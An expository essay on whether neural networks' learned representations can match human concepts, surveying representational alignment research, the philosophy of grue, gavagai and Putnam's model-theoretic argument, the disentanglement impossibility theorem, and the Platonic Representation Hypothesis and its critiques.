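# Whether a machine's learned view of the world can be made to match human concepts and causal reasoning

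## What it means for a machine's concepts to match ours

Neural networks learn to predict or classify by adjusting internal numbers that nobody chose. Researchers in several fields ask whether those numbers correspond to the concepts that people use. People group lizards with other animals, but Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* that an image classifier called ViT-B placed lizards close to some plants and fruits in its internal representation, because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Yet classifiers of this kind did about as well as people at identifying the boundaries between categories of objects.

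The subject has no settled name. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines "representational alignment" as how far two or more systems, biological or artificial, agree in their internal representations, and lists other names for it, including "conceptual alignment" and "latent space alignment". Some of the researchers it surveys measure how far two systems agree. Others build a common space into which both systems' representations fit, or retrain one system to bring it closer to the other. The better-known sense of "alignment" is AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Here, "match" will mean agreement between concepts or representations, and "alignment" on its own will mean AI alignment.

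### Representations, probes and concepts

A network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output, such as the right label for a picture or the next word of a text, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure, repeated an enormous number of times, is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It does not specify what the units in the middle layers should represent, so they end up encoding whatever helps reduce the error.

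The numbers that an input produces in those layers are the network's *representation* of that input. Researchers usually treat a representation as a point, because a list of a thousand numbers gives the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Lampinen and Greff explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025) that in a vision model, the points for two sheep are close together and the points for a sheep and a cake are far apart.

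Some of the numbers may act as *latent variables*, quantities that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. A doctor who suspects measles after seeing a fever and a rash is using one, because the doctor can see the symptoms but not the infection. In a network, a latent variable may be a direction in the space of representations, spread over many units, which is one reason a network's latent variables are hard to identify.

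*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the *linear probe*, a common tool for finding out what a representation contains. A researcher collects inputs for which she already knows some property, records the network's internal numbers on each, and trains a simple classifier to predict the property from those numbers. The classifier is "linear" because it only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding security flaws in software, gives the example of training a separate probe after each layer to predict how many lines a piece of code has. If such a simple classifier succeeds on new inputs, the representation must contain the property in a fairly plain form, but this does not show whether the network uses the property.

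The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts the building blocks of thoughts and describes three competing accounts of what they are: mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects such as the meanings of words. On the ability account, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. This account is useful for comparing machines with humans because both abilities can be tested. Here, a *concept* therefore means a way of sorting things, along with the inferences that go with the sorting. Searching for a concept inside a network also relies on the first account, since it presupposes that some identifiable pattern of activity underlies the ability. An agent's *ontology* is its whole set of concepts: the kinds, properties and relations it uses to describe the world.

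### Four standards of matching

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* notes that much of the work on vision compared how people and networks classify, while other work compared their representations directly. It helps to separate four standards for how closely a machine's sorting and inferring must agree with a person's before the two count as having the same concept.

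1. *Agreement in answers*: human and machine classify or judge the same cases alike. A person and a classifier both write "lizard" under the same fifty photographs.
2. *Agreement in similarity*: human and machine treat the same things as near to or far from one another. Given pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat, both pick the starfish as the odd one out.
3. *Translatability*: someone can compute each human concept from the machine's variables, and the result is correct even where people cannot check it. From the internal numbers of a model that monitors a bridge, an engineer can calculate whether a beam has cracked, including beams that no inspector can reach.
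4. *Agreement under intervention*: changing a variable inside the machine has the effects that the human concept says it should have. In a network that draws faces, turning up the variable for the width of the mouth widens the mouth and leaves the eyes alone.

A system can meet one of these and fail the next. Agreement in answers depends heavily on the cases tested. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites a classifier that had attached the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. Its answers match people's as long as the test photographs show wolves in snow and other animals elsewhere. A classifier can also draw category boundaries in the right places but judge similarity very differently from people. Given the fox, the starfish and the cat, most vision models go by background and texture and pick the cat. When Muttenthaler and colleagues drew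 such triplets from broadly different categories, ViT-B agreed with the majority of people 36% of the time. Random picks would agree 33% of the time, and agreement among people was 62%.

Agreement in similarity does not guarantee translatability either. Suppose people judge photographs of a real apple and a good wax one to be the same, although the wax one has a faint seam that shows in the image. A model that reproduced these judgements perfectly would put both photographs at the same point, so no translator could work out from that point which apple is edible. A less human-like model might have kept the information about the seam. Pushing a model hard towards one standard can therefore make it do worse on another.

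Translatability does not guarantee that intervention will work, because a probe may detect a property that the network never uses. For example, a probe might find a program's length in a language model's internal numbers because length affects many of them. Changing those numbers along the direction the probe found may not change anything the model writes about the program.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull but respond differently when their weights are changed. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing parents for the next generation from 15 images at a time. To make the other, Kumar and colleagues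 kept the same architecture, started from random weights and trained with SGD until the network reproduced the skull. They then varied the weights of each network one at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the SGD network, the changes produced meaningless distortions and almost always broke the picture's symmetry.

So two systems can give all the same answers while only one has anything like a separate control for the mouth. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) says more generally that two representations "can be equivalent observationally while disagreeing interventionally". It is less clear how far the skull result applies to large models. The networks are tiny, and people bred one of them by choosing its ancestors by eye, generation after generation, which may well favour networks whose small changes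 make sense to people. For large models, Kumar and colleagues offer hints, including one from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. In three trials of each sum, it always added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly and always got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong. They concede that such errors become harder to find as models grow, which could mean either that the underlying fault has gone or that it remains but no longer produces obvious errors.

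### What an instruction refers to

People give AI systems instructions in human terms, such as "Keep the patient comfortable". A machine can follow that instruction only by using whatever in its model corresponds to "comfortable". If nothing does, or if something slightly different does, the machine may carry out the instruction literally and still do the wrong thing. The risk is greatest in unfamiliar situations, because people and machines extend what they have learned in different ways. In *Aligning generalization between humans and machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2025) describe this difference as crucial to alignment and often overlooked.

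Current practice relies on models understanding words as people do. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values that the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, using ordinary English terms such as honesty, care and good judgement. Because Claude learned from so much human writing, they expect it to reason with human concepts "by default". That expectation is reasonable, but it is an empirical one, and *Value Entanglement* (2026) describes a way in which it can fail. Some language models conflate different kinds of good, so moral worth may influence their judgements of economic worth. In such a model, a word like "good" would refer to a blend that the person using it did not have in mind. The extent of the problem is uncertain because the measurements depend on particular prompts and examples.

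### Whether concepts must come before values

Rane and colleagues go further, arguing that alignment has to start with shared concepts, although most discussion of it concerns values. They start from disagreements between people. A young child who watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one believes that the tall glass holds more. An adult and this child may both want fair shares and still quarrel, because the child lacks the concept of volume, and more talk about fairness would not help.

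Shared words also do not guarantee shared concepts, as the wolf classifier shows. Rane and colleagues give a more serious example, the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian. By their account, the system had no concept of someone crossing a street away from a crosswalk. People can usually assume that others mean the same things by their words, because they have similar bodies and experiences and learned language in similar circumstances. A machine shares much less of this with people, so Rane and colleagues want a higher standard of proof for machines than people apply to one another.

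An earlier paper by the same group, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, gives the argument a mathematical form. It concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and works out which rewards would make the behaviour sensible. By Bayes' rule,

P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R) × P(R),

where R is the person's reward function, a stand-in for her values. To calculate P(path | R), the program assumes that she plans with an accurate picture, T, of where each action leads. Now suppose that Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery stands in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that is unlocked, which Alice does not realise. She goes to the fast-food restaurant. A program that credits her with knowledge of the door concludes that she likes fast food better. In the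 same way, it would take someone who had never heard of bicycle lanes, and was standing in one, to be hoping for a collision.

The remedy is to estimate the person's own simplified picture, T′, along with her rewards:

P(R, T′ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T′) × P(R, T′).

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse a program can do by ignoring T′. The limit grows with the largest reward at stake and the largest difference between T and T′. It also contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. This factor rises from 90 at γ = 0.9 to 9,900 at γ = 0.99, so when the distant future counts for a lot, a small mistake about someone's concepts can lead to a large one about her values. In simulated mazes built like Alice's city, the program that estimated only rewards was confident and wrong in the hard case. The program that also estimated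 T′ was right, although the simulated walker had reached her preferred goal in only one of three demonstrations. A hundred human participants who judged the same routes made inferences much like the second program's.

These results support the claim that inferences about values depend on concepts. They give less support for putting concepts "before" values, because the successful program estimated both together from the same evidence. The program only had to represent that Alice had a mistaken map, and it never adopted the map itself.

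An older argument in moral philosophy suggests that people cannot learn some concepts first and their evaluative point afterwards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* covers concepts that describe and evaluate at the same time, such as *courageous*, *murder* and *chaste*. The philosopher John McDowell argued that if the descriptive part of *chaste* settled by itself what the word applies to, an outsider with no idea why anyone cares about chastity could learn the description and apply the word to new cases just as insiders do. He thought that no such outsider could do this. If he was right, the evaluation helps to determine what the concept covers. *Cruel*, *fair* and *honest* seem to be thick concepts too, and they are the ones that matter most to alignment. The forum post *Thin alignment can't solve thick problems* argues that AI developers train and test for thin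 qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness and miss the thick ones that structure ethical life.

McDowell's second premise rests on intuition, though many philosophers share it. It also requires less than it may seem to. Bernard Williams, who accepted the argument, held that an anthropologist must grasp the point of *chaste* imaginatively but need not endorse it. A machine might likewise learn what people find cruel, and why, without acquiring any tendency to avoid cruelty. The argument does not apply to plain descriptive concepts such as *lizard*, *juice* or *bicycle lane*. For these, a match can come first and agreement on values can build on it. With thick concepts, whoever teaches the concept must also teach its evaluative point, and getting the machine to act on that point is a further task.

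## Why the same predictions allow different concepts

A network that predicts its data well must have picked up something real, but its concepts may not be human ones. They would have to be if only one set of concepts could make those predictions. Several twentieth-century philosophers argued that the data always allow more than one set, even for words as plain as "green" and "rabbit". Machine learning has a theorem with a similar conclusion.

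### Green, grue and the next emerald

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue". For some future time t, a thing is grue if it is green and observed before t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if the second is true, emeralds first dug up after t will be blue.

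Nobody expects blue emeralds, but it is hard to say what is wrong with "grue", which describes things that are green if observed before a date t and blue otherwise. Its definition mentions a date, but Goodman showed that this depends on which words a speaker starts with. He introduced "bleen" for things that are blue if observed before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen", so for that speaker the definition of "green" mentions a date. Goodman's own solution was that people have long used "green" in predictions that came true and have never used "grue". This explains which word people rely on, but a community with a different history would have relied on "grue".

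The classifier that used snow to identify wolves had a concept of this sort, but one photograph of a wolf on grass is enough to reveal the mistake. W. V. Quine described cases in which no future observation would reveal the difference between two concepts.

### Rabbits, and everything except rabbits

In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) imagines a linguist who meets the speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit", waits for another rabbit, says "Gavagai" and watches for signs of assent. Quine explains that this procedure can show that the one-word sentences "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" fit the same occasions, but not what "gavagai" refers to as a word in longer sentences. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an attached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at one means pointing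 at all of them. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one doesn't settle the matter, because the linguist must also guess the translation of "same", and a different guess there can compensate for a different guess about "gavagai". Quine adds that the speakers themselves learned the language from no better evidence.

Quine also generalized the point. Given any one-to-one rule f that assigns each object x a proxy f(x), we can reinterpret every word so that it applies to the proxies of the things it used to apply to. In one of Quine's examples, the proxy of a body is the whole universe minus that body. "Tabitha", which used to name a cat, now names everything except that cat, and "is white" now means "is everything except some white thing". "Tabitha is white" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before, and so is every other sentence, because all the words have shifted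 together. People still say the same things when they see the same cats. Quine concluded that objects matter to a theory only as "neutral nodes" in the structure that connects its sentences to one another and to the evidence.

In the Tabitha case, the two schemes share all their sentences and differ only in what the words stand for. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, considered a deeper kind of disagreement, in which two theories imply the same observations but contradict each other, and swapping their terms does not turn one into the other. He thought it an open question whether every theory has such a rival. If so, two systems could predict equally well forever and still differ in more than their labels.

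### Putnam's unintended interpretations

In *Models and Reality* (1980), Hilary Putnam used similar reasoning against the belief that even a perfect scientific theory might be false. He argued roughly as follows. Suppose scientists arrive at an ideal theory that is consistent, has every virtue they could ask for, and agrees with everything anyone could observe. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent theory of the standard logical kind is true under some interpretation, meaning a collection of objects and an assignment of the theory's words to them. The objects may be peculiar, but a logician can replace any that stand in for observable things with the things themselves, and adjust the assignment so that "red" and "hard" apply correctly to everything people can see and touch. The resulting interpretation fits both the theory and the observations. If an interpretation needs nothing more to be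 the intended one, the theory is true, and it makes no sense to say it might be false.

Putnam argues that a causal theory of reference does not rule out unintended interpretations, because it is "just adding more theory". On such a theory, "cat" refers to cats because cats lead people to use the word. But an unintended interpretation will also assign some unintended relation to the word "causes". He raises the same difficulty for the idea that the brain computes in an inner language. A program's rules concern only what is inside the computer, so it is unclear how they could connect an inner symbol with anything outside.

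A defender of the causal theory can argue that causation itself connects words to things, whatever theory of causation anyone holds. Putnam dismissed this as "metaphysical glue", but the argument is reasonable for a network with a camera, since light from real cats does change the network's internal numbers. It is only a partial answer, because the same light comes from the cat, from the front of the cat and from a patch of fur, and the causal chain alone does not determine which of these the numbers represent.

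Putnam answered his own problem by rejecting the idea that a language's use could be complete while its interpretation was still missing. He wrote, "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can." On this view, an interpretation that swaps cats and dogs is unintended because people do not mean dogs by "cat". This is good advice for comparing a machine's concepts with human ones, because reinterpreting all of a machine's symbols together does not change what the machine does. A program that monitors a bridge gives the same warnings whether its symbol for a beam stands for the beam or for everything except the beam. All four standards of matching concern use, so such a reinterpretation does not affect whether a machine meets them. Problems arise from differences that do affect use but may not appear in the available data.

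### Two generators for the same pictures

Suppose a neural network learns from thousands of unlabeled pictures of a disc. The discs differ only in width and brightness, which vary independently. Learning without labels is called *unsupervised*. Researchers have hoped that it would produce *disentangled* representations, in which a change in one real factor changes just one of the network's variables. In this example, one variable would represent width and another would represent brightness.

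Let z1 be the width and z2 the brightness, each measured from its average in standard units, and let both be independent standard Gaussians, which means that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and u2 = (z1 − z2)/√2.

Sums and differences of independent Gaussians are Gaussian. The variance of u1 is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and so is that of u2. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for variables built in this way means that they are independent. So u1 and u2 are also independent standard Gaussians. They contain the same information, since

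z1 = (u1 + u2)/√2 and z2 = (u1 − u2)/√2.

One generator samples z1 and z2 at random and renders the disc g(z1, z2). A second samples u1 and u2, computes z1 and z2 from them by the formulas above, and renders the same kind of disc. The two generators produce every picture with the same probability. Yet raising u1 by one unit makes the disc both wider and brighter, by about 0.71 units each, and raising u2 makes it wider and dimmer. Each variable of one generator mixes both variables of the other. The second generator has rotated the axes by 45 degrees and flipped one of them. Because the cloud of points is round, rotating by almost any other angle would also mix the variables without changing the probability of any picture.

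Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this does not depend on the bell curve. Their theorem assumes that there are at least two factors and that the factors are independent, with a joint density that is a product of separate ones:

p(z) = p(z1) × p(z2) × … × p(zd), with d > 1.

There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every component of f(z) depends on every component of z (∂fi/∂zj ≠ 0 almost everywhere). The proof turns each case into the Gaussian one. It converts each factor separately into a uniform variable between 0 and 1 and then into a standard Gaussian, rotates the result so that the components mix, and reverses the two conversions. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for factors that are not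 independent, but they did not prove it.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinite data, so collecting more pictures does not help. By contrast, infinite data would be enough for some methods that learn from labels to reach the right answer.

The construction is Quine's proxy function in numerical form. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, write it for any model in which hidden variables z produce an observation x through a function f. For every one-to-one function ξ,

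x = f(z) + noise = (f ∘ ξ⁻¹)(ξ(z)) + noise.

The function ξ replaces each hidden state with a proxy, and the generator undoes the replacement before it produces anything observable.

The large difference from Tabitha is that someone can change the second generator's variables directly. An engineer who turns up u1 to widen the disc will also make it brighter, so the rotated generator agrees with the original on every observation but fails the standard of agreement under intervention. It can still be translatable, because width is a weighted sum of u1 and u2, and a linear probe trained on a few discs of known width would find it. The probe has to be simple for this to mean much, since a translation with no limits can match almost anything to almost anything. The same difficulty returns with the causal tests of networks. The theorem rules out finding the human factors in unlabelled pictures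 when the learner assumes nothing further about them.

Real pictures might have enough structure for a good method to find the factors anyway. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress each picture into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. They tried six methods designed to encourage disentanglement, each at six strengths and from 50 random starting points, on seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest. No score they could compute without labels reliably identified the good runs. When they used labels to choose a setting on one set of images and applied it to another, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen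 one in 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% on the original set.

A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covered more than 14,000 models and reached the same conclusion. It also found that measures of disentanglement sometimes give conflicting results about which representations are disentangled. The study used small networks and toy images, so it is weak evidence about how far large models mix factors that people treat as separate. But it shows that methods designed to separate such factors had not supplied the missing assumption.

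### Natural properties and natural kinds

The philosopher David Lewis thought that the world itself determines which interpretation of a word is right. As van Fraassen (1997) describes the proposal in *Putnam's Paradox*, some classes of things are natural and others are arbitrary. When several interpretations fit the way people use a word, the right one assigns it a more natural class. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not, so "green" means green rather than grue. Lewis could also resist Putnam's charge that this only adds more theory, because on his account the naturalness of the class fixes the meaning, whether or not anyone has a theory of naturalness. Putnam had already rejected the idea that the world could do this, writing that "the world does not pick models or interpret languages."

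If Lewis was right, words have definite referents, but that does little to help a learner. Nothing in the pictures of discs marks width as more natural than the sum of width and brightness. Training that aims solely to reduce error will favour natural classes only where they help to reduce it. Many human concepts are also poor candidates for naturalness. For example, a plant is a weed mostly because a gardener does not want it there.

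Quine looked for the preference in people. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes him as holding that a standard of similarity is "in some sense innate", and in *Pursuit of Truth* he attributes it to evolution. Animals that grouped foods or predators in unhelpful ways would have left fewer descendants. This explains why people agree with one another about emeralds, and why their expectations tend to come true. It gives no reason to expect a network with a different history to group things the same way. ViT-B places lizards near plants, as one would expect if its standard of similarity had to come from something other than evolution. In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), the computer scientist John McCarthy distinguishes philosophical problems that AI must solve from those it must evade, and puts this one in the second group. One way to evade it is to measure the human standard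 and copy it into the machine, which does not require knowing why the standard works.

Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds lies somewhere between these two. For Boyd, a kind is typically a cluster of properties that keep occurring together because some mechanism holds them together. Common descent and shared development hold the features of lizards together, but no mechanism does this for the class of things that look like a lizard among leaves. On this account, some concepts carry over to new cases because the mechanism behind the old cases is still at work. The account also counts against *grue*, because no known mechanism would make an emerald's colour depend on when somebody first saw it.

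Of the three replies, Boyd's is the most useful to scientists, because they can investigate mechanisms. But it does not give a single ontology. An ecologist and a geneticist may sort the same animals differently, each following real mechanisms, and Boyd accepted that the kinds a science recognises depend partly on its aims. Finding a mechanism also usually takes more than observation, so the open question becomes when interventions can reveal causes. A recent mathematical proposal, *natural latents*, is likewise an attempt to find conditions in the world that would guarantee that different agents' variables can be translated into one another.

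### Simplicity and other biases

Goodman's speaker of grue and bleen shows that the length of a definition depends on the words one starts with, so length alone can't justify most scientists' view that *green* is simpler than *grue*. The mathematical theory of complexity, which measures a description by the shortest program that produces it, limits this dependence. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, so large differences in complexity remain, but small ones, like that between *green* and *grue*, may not. Which generator of the discs is simpler also depends on the language. The one built from width and brightness is simpler if the language has operations for width and brightness, and the rotated one is simpler if the basic operations are "wider and brighter" and "wider and dimmer".

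Every learning method has preferences of this sort, which researchers call *inductive biases*. They come from the network's architecture and from the way it is trained. They can matter a great deal. Kumar and colleagues' two skulls are the same picture, but breeding and SGD produced it from very different internal variables. Locatello and colleagues say that the model needs a bias, so that training settles on one solution, and that the data need a matching structure, so that this solution is the true one. Their theorem does not rule this out, and as the *Commentary* notes, some models may simply tend towards the true factors.

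Some assumptions provably make it possible to recover the sources behind the data. If each observation is a linear mixture of independent sources that do not follow a bell curve, a classical method called independent component analysis recovers them. For example, points drawn from two independent uniform variables fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, and near the diamond's left or right corner the vertical coordinate has to be close to zero. The rotated variables are therefore no longer independent, so the mixing can be detected from the data. The functions in Locatello and colleagues' theorem avoid this dependence by bending the square as well as rotating it, which the linearity assumption rules out.

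Zhang and colleagues assume instead that the hidden variables are discrete. In the simplest case they are binary, such as whether a patient has a disease or a pupil has mastered a skill. Two binary variables have only four joint states, which can be rearranged in 24 ways, and eight of these merely swap the variables or flip their values. If the links from hidden variables to observations are sparse and some further conditions hold, then for all but a negligible set of parameter values, the observations alone determine the hidden variables up to relabelling.

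This property is *identifiability*: the data single out one set of latent variables, up to harmless changes. For continuous variables, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, give a common form of it. Each learned variable Zj must be related to a true one by

Zj = ψj(Z*π(j)),

where π renumbers the variables and ψj is an invertible change of scale. Whether the change of scale is harmless depends on the use. Zhang and colleagues object that a cut-off imposed on a learned scale can shift in meaning when the scale changes, which would matter to a doctor who wants to know whether a patient counts as ill.

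These results remove the indeterminacy if their assumptions hold, but a good fit to the data does not show that the assumptions are true. If a disease comes in degrees, a model with several yes-or-no variables may still fit the symptoms quite well, even though the variables correspond to nothing in the patient. Stating the assumptions openly is nevertheless useful, because a doctor can dispute the claim that a disease is all or nothing more easily than a rotation hidden in a network's internal numbers. Even a sound assumption does not guarantee success in practice. When Li and colleagues compared training tasks on a benchmark called CausalVerse, they found that the value of causal constraints depended strongly on the training task used with them.

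### How children manage

A toddler who has heard "rabbit" a few times easily applies it to new rabbits but not to their ears. In Quine's account, a child's first words are whole sentences, such as "Milk" or "Mama", learned in situations where an adult shares the experience and can correct the child. Psychologists such as Ellen Markman have added that children already expect a new noun to name a whole object and to extend to other things of the same kind.

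A few examples are enough to teach a child a word because the child and the adult teaching it have much the same expectations. A child who expected words to work like "grue" would do well in every lesson until t. Children's success is therefore evidence that shared biases can settle which concept is meant, not that examples alone could. Their success doesn't rule out Quine's proxies either, but Quine saw no hidden fact there for the child to get wrong, since he found "nothing in linguistic meaning beyond what is to be gleaned from overt behavior".

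A network trained only on unlabelled photographs has neither the child's biological inheritance nor the child's teachers. A network trained on human writing has a partial substitute for the teachers, because people chose the words in its data. To predict when they write "wide" and when "bright", it has to track a distinction they already draw. The text therefore works partly as a set of labels, which the theorem about unsupervised learning assumes the network doesn't have.

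## Whether large models converge on one picture of the world

Locatello and colleagues proved that training can end in many different representations, but they did not show that it usually does. If networks with different designs and different data kept arriving at the same representation, the alternatives would matter less in practice. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks trained for different purposes, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are already converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, photographs and captions are both shadows of the same events, and a network that learns enough about either should come to represent the events themselves.

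### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why models might converge. First, a representation that serves many tasks must satisfy more constraints than one that serves a few, so fewer representations qualify. Second, if there is one best representation, larger networks can come closer to it, whatever their design. Third, Huh and colleagues suggest that networks' tendency towards simple solutions strengthens with size, which would keep large networks from fitting the same data in different, elaborate ways.

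These pressures narrow the options, but not necessarily to one. For example, a network that can calculate an answer as a weighted sum of a disc's width and brightness can calculate it equally well from two rotated variables, each a mixture of width and brightness. More tasks of this sort would therefore not favour either set.

Huh and colleagues also prove that learners would converge in a simplified world made up of separate events. Their learner is *contrastive*: it learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. It represents observations a and b as points f(a) and f(b), and it does best when the inner product of the points (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results) is

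⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. A pair that does so four times as often as chance gets log 4, or about 1.39, plus the constant. If every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and neither loses any information, then captions occur together exactly as often as the corresponding pictures do. An ideal vision learner and an ideal language learner will therefore end up with the same similarities.

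Real pictures and captions lose information, and Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". For the easier case of colours, they counted how often colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and separately took the representations of 20 colour words from language models. Both gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

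Even in the simplified world, the proof shows only that models converge on the similarities between items. Rotating or flipping the axes leaves every distance and inner product unchanged, so the two generators of discs would count as having the same representation. Two models can therefore converge in this sense without agreeing on the effects of an intervention.

### Two measures of similarity

Two networks rarely have the same number of dimensions, so researchers can't compare their coordinates directly. They compare how each network arranges the same set of items. Huh and colleagues mostly used *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*. For each item i, they find its k nearest neighbours in network A, written NA(i), and its k nearest in network B, written NB(i), and count how many appear in both. The score is the average share over all n items:

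overlap(A, B) = (1/n) × Σi |NA(i) ∩ NB(i)| / k.

Suppose that two networks each place five pictures along a line, and that k = 2.

| Picture | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | fox, lizard | fox, lizard | 1 |
| fox | 1 | 1 | cat, lizard | cat, lizard | 1 |
| lizard | 3 | 6 | fox, cat | fern, moss | 0 |
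| fern | 7 | 7 | moss, lizard | lizard, moss | 1 |
| moss | 8 | 9 | fern, lizard | fern, lizard | 1 |

The overlap is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8, even though the two networks disagree about whether a lizard belongs with animals or plants. The score is this high partly because the set is small. Each picture has only four possible neighbours, so random choices would already give 2/4 = 0.5. The cat also has the lizard as a neighbour in both networks only because the set contains no third mammal.

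*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses all the similarities at once. Shift each network's points so that their average is at zero. Let Kij be the inner product of items i and j in network A, and Lij the inner product of the same items in network B. Then

CKA(A, B) = Σij Kij Lij / √(Σij Kij² × Σij Lij²).

The score is 1 if the similarities in one network are a fixed multiple of those in the other. With one dimension, as here, CKA is the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, which is 0.89. Researchers call CKA a *global* measure because it depends on the similarity of every pair, including pairs with nothing in common. Huh and colleagues preferred to compare neighbours partly for this reason. They doubted that the exact similarity a network assigns to an orange and Bill Gates matters, and they had found only a very weak trend with CKA.

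In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other, measured what share of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two layers had in common, and kept the highest average score. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. The highest overlap was about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 (10/1,023) for unrelated representations. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

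In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had more similar representations. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how similarly vision models represent each picture, and shows that selecting pictures by this measure changes how similar vision and language models appear.

### How much similarity comes from size

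Larger models might score higher just because they are larger. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calculated the score each measure gives two unrelated representations. The expected score for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of pictures, regardless of the network's size. The expected score for CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions. When each of only a thousand pictures has thousands of coordinates, some patterns in the two networks will match by chance. In Huh and colleagues' comparison, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, so wider models would have scored higher on CKA even if they had nothing in common with the others.

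Comparing deeper networks also tends to raise the highest score that arises by chance. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 50.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and repeating the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers. After many shuffles they took a threshold τ that unrelated pairs exceed at most 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score s:

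corrected score = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)).

If the raw score is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, for example, the corrected score is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

Before correction, a language model's CKA with the vision models had a correlation of 0.86 with its ability. After correction the correlation fell to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. For neighbour overlap the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models did not agree on distances, even among close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, not on the overall arrangement. They call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis* and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

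Agreement on neighbours could still help match concepts. To group a lizard with other animals, a network needs to put it near them, but it doesn't need to get the distances right. How much this helps depends on how near the neighbours are.

### What happens with millions of pictures

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 pictures is about 1% of the set, and in such a small set the nearest picture may not be very similar. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore kept the original 1,024 pictures but searched for their neighbours in much larger sets. For a photograph of a car, a vision model can find a car in the same pose in a larger set, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two models choose different neighbours even though both are good matches.

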